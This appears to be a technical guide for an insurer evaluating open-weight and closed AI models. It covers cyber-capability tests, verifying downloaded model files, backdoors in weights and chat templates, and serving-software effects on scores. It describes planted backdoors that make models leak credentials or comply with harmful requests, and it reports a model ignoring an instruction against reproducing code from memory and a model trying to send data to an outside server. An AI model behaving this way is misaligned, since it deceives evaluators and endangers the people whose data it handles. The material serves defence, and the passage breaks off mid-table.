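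The delay doesn't seem to have been enough. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that Anthropic and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in September that GLM-5.3 was not far behind leading American models at cyberattacks, and that Anthropic got past the model's safeguards fairly easily. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found in October that the safeguards did little.

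Irregular tested the officially released GLM-5.3 files on 13 simulated cyberattacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

Irregular also looked at how the model got its answers, which matters more to the insurer. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the model searched open-source code for flaws the researchers had planted. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. No rule forbade this, but it meant the test partly measured memory, and cutting off internet access would not have prevented it. Irregular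 had seen closed models do the same.

In another set of tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code anyway and reached correct answers that way, so an evaluator who checked only the answers would have marked them correct.

An AI agent that handles insurance claims could fail in the same way, by opening other customers' files when the insurer has forbidden it and still proposing the right payment. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before they give it more access or autonomy. Few benchmark scores in a system card measure this, because most count correct answers.

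### What public institutes add

Government institutes have skills and access that few customers can match. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights.

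The institutes first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known security flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in 0 of 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The gap between Kimi K3 and the most capable models is clear, but 0 of 41 doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can never achieve arbitrary code execution. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

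The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

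The network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately included a way in. The institutes therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. They call the assessment preliminary. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

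The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The published gap therefore reflects what the models can do when safeguards don't stop them. The gap would probably be smaller for someone with an ordinary account, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

### How far open-weight models lag

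In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI also estimates how long open-weight models take to match the cyber capabilities of closed ones. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

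AISI is less confident in the lag it measured on longer attacks, because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. But the estimate doesn't show whether open models will catch up as quickly after the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

A lag in hacking also doesn't show how far behind an open model is at reading insurance policies. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made a broader estimate of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the research group Epoch AI reached a similar estimate of four months. Mozilla compared models that customers reach through an API. In its data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the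 best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. The four-month lag could therefore be about right for option C but much too short for option B if the insurer can afford only modest hardware.

The insurer can't count on a public institute to test the model it wants. The US government's voluntary safety review for AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*), though CAISI has assessed some of them anyway. There may be no official report for a less prominent or newly released model.

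### Model Risk Bench and the Safety Index

Rankings cover more models in less depth. Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA launched on 1 December 2026, combines the risk list from the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance with tests and further training. Developers can use it to find a weakness, train the model to correct it and measure the effect. Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that NVIDIA started in July, helped build it, and it is available on GitHub.

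The same risk list is now part of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public ranking of open-weight and closed models by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the index tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Without the legitimate requests, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Household claims often involve arson or burglary, and sometimes death, so an agent that refused to discuss these subjects would be useless to the insurer.

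The index could help the insurer rule out a model that does badly on both kinds of request, but it is less helpful for choosing between two that do well. For that, the insurer would first need to know whether Artificial Analysis tested the weights alone or a service with filters, and on which endpoint. Developers may also train their models to pass these particular tests, since Model Risk Bench supplies the tests and the training together. A better score might then come from greater safety or only from preparation for the tests. NVIDIA also has a stake in the results, because it publishes open-weight models and is expected to buy Hugging Face, which is contributing to the suite.

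### Which evidence carries over

The insurer can rely on a result if the evaluator tested the same weights, at the same precision, with the same safeguards, on a task close enough to the insurer's own. If any of these differs in a way that could change the result, the insurer needs a new test.

| Evidence | A: closed model, developer's API | B: open weights, own servers | C: open weights, third-party host |
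|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Carry over until the developer changes the model | Carry over for the official files, if testers also tried modified versions | As in B, if the host runs the official files |
| Refusal tests with the developer's filters on | Carry over if the insurer's account has the same filters | New test | New test |
| Refusal tests of the weights alone | Show what is left if the filters fail | Carry over until the insurer retrains or compresses the model | Carry over if the host confirms the files and precision |
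| General benchmarks and rankings | Useful for a shortlist | Useful for a shortlist of models that fit the hardware | Useful for a shortlist |
| Obedience to the insurer's restrictions | New test | New test | New test |
| Accuracy on claims | New test | New test | New test |

The insurer has to test accuracy and obedience itself under every option, so the cost of those tests is no reason to prefer one.

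The options differ mainly in the evidence about safeguards. In A, the insurer can use most of what the developer has published, but only while the developer keeps the same version and filters. In B, it can use results for the weights alone and has to test any filters it adds. In C, whether even the results for the weights apply depends on which weights the host has loaded and how it runs them. If the host won't confirm both in writing, the insurer should treat the endpoint as an untested model, even if the original model's card reports good results.

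## Verifying the origin and integrity of a downloaded model

In option B, the insurer's two engineers can check whether they have the files the evaluators tested. They need to find the developer's own repository, pin the exact revision, compare the files' hashes, verify the developer's signature if there is one, scan the files and record the results. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend establishing where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Help Net Security quotes their reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." For example, a tampered copy may handle all of the insurer's test claims correctly.

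### Finding the right files

Sites such as Hugging Face keep each model in a repository, a folder whose address combines an account name with a model name. Anyone can open an account, so a convincing imitation is easy to make. In spring 2026 someone using the account "Open-OSS" published a repository that copied, almost word for word, OpenAI's description of Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal data from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the repository's start-up script installed malware that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated both numbers. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a repository is genuine. The engineers should instead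 follow the link from the developer's own website.

A correct address can also lead to the wrong files. If a developer renames or closes its account and the site lets a stranger register the old name, a script that uses the old address may download the stranger's model. The insurer can avoid this by keeping a private copy of the files and installing only from it.

The engineers also need to specify which revision to download. Every change to a repository creates a new revision with its own identifier, and download tools usually fetch the latest one unless the user specifies another. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that a security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five models, all advertised as uncensored. One account had published two of them on 14 and 16 November 2026. Both files contained malware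 after the end of the model data, but nothing to run it. On 26 November the account's owner changed the chat template, a small program stored in the same file. Applications that loaded the new version then ran the malware, which sent saved browser passwords to the attacker. Someone who tried the first model safely on 14 November and let it update automatically could have lost their passwords twelve days later.

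### What a hash proves and what a signature adds

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the string is always 64 characters long, and changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of the insurer's copy matches the one the developer published, the files are the same.

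Checking a model's hash only helps if the published hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash next to it too, so a hash on the developer's own website is better evidence than one on the download page. Download sites do get attacked; CBS News reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

A digital signature lets the insurer check the files without relying on either website's security. The developer signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. The signing system Sigstore also ties each signature to a user's login and records it in a public log, as Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry*. A developer that watches the log can notice signatures that someone else made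 in its name.

Whoever made the fake Privacy Filter could also have signed it, and the signature would have been valid for "Open-OSS". The engineers should therefore decide whose signature they expect before they check it, as CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The paper also recommends that developers sign a manifest, which lists the hashes of all the model's files. The customer verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes each hash and compares it with the one listed. It's best to do this straight after downloading and again just before loading the model, because someone could alter the stored files in between.

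If the developer signs only the weights, an attacker can change the templates and configuration files without affecting the signature, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes. Signing the whole release protects those files too. Customers also have to check the signature, and few systems do this automatically. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. The insurer's engineers would probably have to add the check to their own start-up script.

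Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the developer's training was clean. If an employee plants a backdoor before the developer signs the files, the signature will still be valid. CoSAI suggests that developers sign once when training ends and again at publication, which would expose changes made in between but not earlier ones. Outsiders also can't verify the training by repeating it and checking for identical weights, because training doesn't produce exactly the same weights twice, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*.

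### Files that can run code

Loading a model can be enough to infect a computer. Many older models come as Pickle files, Python's own format for saving data. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can include commands that the computer runs. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Safetensors files hold only numbers and their labels, so an attacker cannot hide such commands in them. F5 Labs, the research group of the security company F5, recommends Safetensors where possible and advises against loading untrusted Pickle files. The insurer can refuse to accept any models in Pickle format.

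A download can be unsafe even if its weight files are safe. Some models need custom Python code from their repository, and this code can do whatever the insurer's server allows. The engineers should read the code before they run it, or choose a model that their serving software supports without custom code.

The chat template is easier to overlook. It arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the format the model expects, and it runs every time someone uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can put a backdoor in the template without access to the model's training or the servers that run it. An altered template could, for example, add an instruction to approve the claim whenever a certain phrase appears. If the weights are stored in separate files from the template,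 their hashes would still match.

The tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens, matters for a similar reason. If someone swapped the entries for "covered" and "excluded", the model would read one word as the other, and the agent could misjudge claims even though the model's weights were intact. So the engineers should compare the hashes of all the files, including the small ones.

A malware scanner can find some malicious code in Pickle files, scripts and templates, but F5 Labs warns that a download site's own scan does not guarantee that a file is safe. The engineers should run their own scan and first load the model on an isolated machine without customer data or an internet connection.

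### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights is hidden behaviour that the model learned to show only when a trigger appears, such as a rare phrase or a particular customer's name. A malware scanner can't find it because it contains no code. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to include the trigger. A six-letter string, for example, has about 309 million possibilities, and the testers wouldn't know to look for one. The insurer could run ten years of claims through the agent, about 360,000 at its current rate, and see nothing wrong.

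Planting a backdoor can be cheap. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes doing so for less than $50 in total. The company gave Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model extra training on a rented GPU, using a public dataset in which it had altered some examples. The researchers then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it handed over a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. The model started the attack in all 50 test prompts with the trigger and chose the correct action in all 50 without it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes planting backdoors in five open-weight models of different designs, all of which otherwise behaved normally.

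In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They wanted it to comply with harmful requests when it saw a meaningless code, and to refuse them otherwise. The model has a separate memory in the form of a large table of learned values, which it looks up as it reads. The researchers left the table unchanged and altered only the weights that control how its values enter the rest of the model. These are 0.019% of the model's 176 billion weights.

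The attack worked about half the time. On 115 harmful requests from one benchmark, the altered model complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. On 50 requests from another, the figures were 64% and zero. The original model complied with only 3.5% and zero even with the trigger, so the trigger alone wasn't responsible. The altered model also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An insurer that tested both versions without the trigger would have little reason to suspect either.

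In both the ProjectDiscovery and BadEngram attacks, the researchers changed a model that its developer had already published, so comparing the files with the official hashes would have exposed the changes. Fogel and colleagues built a tool that makes this comparison, and it accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. They note that it can't catch a model that was already malicious when its developer signed it.

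To do that, the insurer would need a scanner that examines the weights themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft announced research towards one for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner looks for three signs of how a trigger affects a model's internal behaviour, and its makers report few false alarms, according to Briefly's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. A low false-alarm rate doesn't show how many backdoors the scanner misses. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next six months after the announcement, so good results on earlier models wouldn't show that the scanner can find a backdoor in that model's memory.

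Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concluded in July that the industry still lacked tools to detect backdoors reliably. Semgrep sells security software, but it argued for independent auditors rather than a scanner. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 to anyone who could find a backdoor hidden in one of seven open models. The organiser says that every open-source scanner tried on the models passed them as clean, and that several rated a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the backdoor. This is weak evidence, since it comes from the organiser and the models are tiny. Still, the insurer shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor. Getting unaltered files from a developer it has reason to trust will probably protect it more than scanning.

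A model whose files are unaltered can still behave in ways that tests miss. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing while writing a rule to detect malicious downloads. According to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reported that outside researchers thought the model had more likely picked up a habit in training. That seems the better explanation, though Cohere couldn't establish whether the behaviour was deliberate.

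The insurer would have trouble finding such behaviour whatever its cause. If it occurred once in 100,000 actions, a test of 1,000 actions would have only a 1% chance of showing it. An agent that took ten actions per claim would make such an attempt about once every three months (illustrative figures). Blocking the model server's outgoing internet connections is much easier than finding the behaviour in advance, and would make it harder for a backdoored model to send customer data to an attacker.

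### Tracing a model's ancestors

Many open-weight models are made from other models, by fine-tuning, quantizing or distilling one, or by merging the weights of several. Casper and colleagues note that each extra stage gives someone another chance to add harmful behaviour and makes it harder to determine who is responsible. A repository's name is little help in establishing a model's origin. One of the malicious repositories that The Hacker News listed had a name suggesting a Qwen model distilled from Claude Opus.

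Testers can sometimes check which earlier models a model was built from. Light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so comparing two sets of weights can give strong evidence that one model comes from the other. A merged model may resemble several earlier models. Distillation is the hardest to establish, because the new model can have a different design and entirely different weights. Testers can look for unusual phrases and mistakes that both models share, but these may also come from training on the same web pages. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that existing methods of recording software's origins can't fully represent these relationships.

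A model's origin can be unclear even when its weights are public, as a dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared statistical patterns in the model's weights with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied having built on another company's model. A close match in such patterns is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show how the similarity arose. A customer evaluating Pangu Pro MoE should record its parent model as disputed and check whether Alibaba's licence terms would cause a problem if HonestAGI were right.

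Quantized copies matter most for option B, because the insurer may not be able to afford hardware for the full model. Someone other than the developer often makes these copies, so the developer's signature doesn't cover them. Whoever makes a copy can sign it, but the signature proves only who made it, and a dishonest person can sign an altered copy.

A better check is to repeat the compression from the original files and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. None recorded everything needed for this check, and all omitted details of the computer and software set-up, which can change the result. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce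 any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone, but after working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight compressed files exactly. This suggests that the main problem is poor record-keeping. Even an exact match would only rule out tampering during compression, because a malicious original would produce a malicious copy.

To avoid having to trust a stranger's copy, the insurer should use the developer's own quantized version, if there is one, or download the original and quantize it itself.

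### Checking the licence

Before downloading hundreds of gigabytes, the engineers should read the licence file in the revision they plan to use, since the label on the repository's page may be wrong or out of date. They need to confirm that the licence allows commercial use at the insurer's scale and changes such as fine-tuning and quantization, and that it doesn't forbid anything they plan to do with the outputs.

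Some licences are quick to check. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence, which allows unrestricted commercial use without usage caps or registration, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The Apache 2.0 licence generally allows commercial use, modification and redistribution if users keep the required notices, according to Entrepreneur. A licence that the developer wrote needs a closer reading, probably by a lawyer.

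For a fine-tuned or merged model, the engineers should also read the licences of the models it was built from. Someone who fine-tunes a model and labels the result "MIT" may have had no right to remove the original developer's restrictions. The insurer should save a dated copy of every licence it relies on, in case the developer later changes the page.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials records what a system contains and where each part came from. Standard formats such as CycloneDX's ML-BOM exist, but a small insurer could start with a table. This example for option B uses an invented model and illustrative details.

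| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and developer | Example-32B-Instruct, Example Labs |
| Source | Official repository, reached through a link on the developer's website |
| Revision | 7c41e09b, downloaded 9 November 2026 |
| Weights | 14 Safetensors files; all SHA-256 hashes match the signed manifest |
| Signature | Valid; signed by Example Labs' release account, as expected |
| Other files | Tokenizer, chat template and configuration match the manifest; no custom code |
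| Parent models | None, according to the developer; no independent confirmation |
| Training data | Not published |
| Quantization | 4-bit, by the insurer; tool version, compiler settings, calibration file and final hash on record |
| Licence | Apache 2.0; copy saved 9 November 2026 |
| Scans | No malware found; backdoor scan found nothing |
| Serving software | Name and version on record; security flaws checked separately |
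| Open risks | Backdoor from the developer's own training; unknown training data |
| Responsible person | Head of claims technology; next review in February 2027 |

The quantization entry is longer than the others because Liu and Tsai found that these details determine whether anyone can reproduce the quantized file. The calibration file contains statistics that the quantization tool uses in selecting which weights to preserve most accurately. When the researchers recomputed a calibration file from scratch, it didn't match the original, so the insurer should keep the original as well as its hash.

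The record is most useful when something goes wrong. If researchers announce a problem with the model's chat template, the engineers can find out in minutes whether they use the affected revision. If the model on the server no longer matches the recorded hash, they know it has changed, even if the agent still seems to work.

### What an API customer can check

In option A, the insurer has no files to check. It can confirm that its software connects to the developer's real server and record the model version named in each response, but the developer supplies that name. For anything more, the insurer mostly depends on attestations, which are signed statements by the developer or host about what it runs. CoSAI describes attestations that cover a model's files, its origin or its score on a particular test. The signature shows the insurer who is accountable for the statement, but the statement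 could still be false.

Liu and Tsai describe a stronger form of evidence from special hardware called trusted execution environments, which sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In option C, a host with suitable hardware could use one to show which weights it had loaded, and the insurer could compare their hash with the official one. A closed model has no public file to compare, so a matching hash would show only that the developer was running the same weights as before. That would still help the insurer decide whether to repeat its tests.

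Without such hardware, the insurer in option C can use its written questions to ask the host for the model's repository, revision and hashes. It would also need to test the service itself regularly to catch a host that substitutes another model without saying so.

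## Checking that the model is served as its developer intended

If the file hashes match in option B, or the host in option C confirms the revision, the insurer knows which weights it is using. It still doesn't know whether the agent will perform as the developer reported, because a difference at any step in serving the model can change the result. The serving software applies the chat template, then repeatedly calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, until the answer ends or reaches a limit. A parser then looks for tool calls in the answer and passes them to the insurer's systems.

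### The chat template and the tool-call parser

An engineer who ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular serving program, describes in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* how badly these steps can go wrong. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones, while the same model on vLLM produced only 218 valid calls.

Most of the failures came from the template. For security reasons, vLLM passed a template only the settings it explicitly declared, and Kimi's template didn't declare the one that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed into the prompt as stray code. Finally, the parser accepted call identifiers in only one format and discarded valid calls that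 used another.

After the fixes, vLLM produced 1,007 valid tool calls and 318 invalid ones. Some of the invalid calls were to tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the request. The API also renames earlier calls into the standard format before the model reads them. Neither feature came with the weights, so part of the official API's good score came from Moonshot's software.

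The choice of parser can change which version of a model scores higher. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on 20 tasks in which tools temporarily failed. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit version, but 15 points lower when Hu rescored the same logs with a stricter parser.

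### Length limits and sampling settings

An endpoint's context limit caps how much text the model can take in. If a claim file is too long, the software may reject it or cut part of it off, which could remove the exclusion that decides the claim. Endpoints usually have a separate limit on the length of the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 school maths problems and changed only this answer limit. The model scored 0.08% with 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens, a more plausible setting, it scored 51.55% because 59% of the answers were cut off.

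Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while top-p excludes the least likely ones. A repetition penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, which can harm a calculation that must repeat numbers. Users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, and Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode.

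### Quantization

Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 slightly changes the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. This matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a small change can reverse their order. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) calculates that rounding to 4 bits also shrinks the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 140 to 35 gigabytes, so they fit on one GPU instead of two.

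The same paper summarises work by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. They found no measurable loss from the 8-bit format FP8, a loss of 1–3% from another 8-bit format, and 4-bit results that often rivalled the 8-bit ones. These results are reassuring for question answering, but less so for agents, which also have to use tools over many steps.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on simulated customer service, with 456 conversations for each version of a model. On telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. This barely affected the score because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered.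 When the researchers counted only conversations with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit version.

Quantization mostly made an existing type of error more frequent. Qwen-3.6-27B almost never invented tools at either 16 or 4 bits. No model got significantly worse on retail tasks, where the typical mistake was a wrong customer or order number. The 8-bit versions did about as well as the originals everywhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found that quantized coding agents can keep their accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. The insurer should therefore count both failed tool calls and correct results at 4 bits, especially if its claims system stops after one or two errors.

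### Attention code and the choice of serving program

Attention is the part of the calculation in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Different programs for this calculation add up the same numbers in different orders. Computers round as they go, so the totals differ slightly, which can change a token and then the rest of the answer. When Verma changed only the attention code within one serving program, the text changed on 39–55% of prompts. Different wording isn't necessarily worse, but it means the insurer can't test an installation by looking for identical answers.

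Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how the whole serving program affects a model's scores. They ran five open-weight models on five programs and a reference implementation, keeping each model's weights, the prompts, the 16-bit precision and the type of GPU the same. They set the software to always pick the most likely token and averaged 12 runs of each combination. On the school maths problems, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.5% on the reference implementation and 61.9% on Ollama.

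Two of Ollama's defaults explained most of the gap. It applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and switching this off by setting it to 1.0 raised the score by 11.7 points. It also added a start-of-text token that the prompt didn't need, even though the researchers had configured it not to change the prompt. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. Other differences were harder to remove. Many programs save time by reusing calculations when several prompts begin with the same text. Switching this off in Ollama changed the same model's score on a science test by 3.5 points, or seven of the 198 questions.

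The 16.6-point spread is an extreme case. The three Qwen3 models in the study varied by less than half a point on the maths problems, though by three to five points on the science test. The researchers tested only models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and mostly sent them one request at a time, whereas a busy server handles many at once.

The serving program also affected safety. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its refusals) varied by 8.9 points between programs. So even in option B, the insurer should repeat a sample of the developer's refusal tests on its own server before relying on the published results.

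### The same model from different hosts

A customer of a third-party host gets the combined effect of all these choices, usually without seeing them. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints that served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their overall quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The longest input that an endpoint could handle with at least 90% accuracy ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens.

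The 9.5-point gap on AIME could be due to chance, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gap is about three of them. The paper also gives the gap as 12.5 points elsewhere. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between groups of endpoints. The six sold as FP8 or under names such as "Turbo" scored on average 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 that the researchers classed as 16-bit, and 5.5 points lower on another maths test.

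It isn't clear that FP8 caused this, because Kurtic and colleagues found FP8 almost harmless. OpenAI released most of the model's weights only in a 4-bit format, according to its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, so no host began with 16-bit originals of those weights. Hosts may also have cut other costs in their cheaper products. For a customer, it is enough to know that the cheaper endpoints did worse and to test one before buying it.

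Ordinary question-and-answer tests may miss such differences. In August 2026 a security lab at Tencent compared DeepSeek's official API with six other hosts. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six gave a statistically different mix of answers to 12 fixed prompts, while a second check of the official API matched the first. How far a host deviated had little to do with its accuracy on hard science questions. However, the host with the most erratic output passed 82.6% of the command-line tasks that needed the least text from the model and 13.6% of those that needed the most. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the host probably caused only part of that drop.

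Hosts also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. List prices tended to stay close to the developer's, but speed, context length, supported features and error messages varied much more. An endpoint that returns an empty error message can leave the claims agent waiting for a policy that will never arrive. The researchers run AI Ping, a service that chooses between hosts for its customers, so they benefit if hosts look different. They didn't test whether the answers were equally good.

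### Tests that developers publish for hosts

After gpt-oss performed inconsistently across hosts in August 2025, Willison (2025) called for a suite of tests that hosts and their customers could run. Several developers now publish one. Moonshot said in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that it built its first suite because Kimi K2's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors". According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the suite sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot gave its own API and compares when and how the model calls tools.

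Its successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out with Kimi K2.6 and has six tests. The first checks whether the endpoint enforces the right sampling settings, and a host has to pass it before running the others. The other five cover reading text in images, understanding other images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming, though Moonshot AI hasn't published the programming test. The mathematics test uses long answers because they expose memory faults and quantization damage that short ones hide. Moonshot gives its own API's scores for comparison, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

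Other developers set explicit pass marks. MiniMax offers a verifier for its M2 model, and EvalScope's *minimax_verifier* says that a correct installation should reach 98% on both tool-call matching and valid formatting. For gpt-oss, OpenAI provides a quick tool-call test, which an endpoint should complete with no invalid requests and a success rate above 90%. OpenAI then recommends comparing scores on AIME, with 16 attempts per problem, and on a science test, with eight.

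These verifiers are the best starting point for a customer, but they measure similarity to the developer's own service. Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it tests, so it benefits when they do badly. A host could also recognise the published prompts and treat them better than ordinary requests. The insurer should add some prompts of its own.

### The insurer's conformance check

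A conformance check tests whether an installation works as the developer intended, not whether the model handles claims well. The insurer's engineers start with the developer's recommended template, sampling settings and length limits. They then try to reproduce two or three published scores, using the developer's scoring code if possible. Verma scored the same set of answers with three different rules for finding the final number and got results ranging from 54.6% to 90.4%.

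The engineers also need to know how large a difference chance can produce. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error of a single run is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.6 percentage points if the developer reports 84% on 500 questions. Both the developer's and the insurer's runs vary, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and a gap of up to about 4.5 points could be due to chance. The real margin is usually smaller, because both runs use the same questions. The engineers can estimate it by repeating their own run a few times.

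The next checks use 200 prompts that should trigger tool calls and 100 invented claim files of 60,000 tokens, each with one fact, such as the policy excess, hidden at a random point. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Test | Developer's figure | B, first run | B, after fixes | C |
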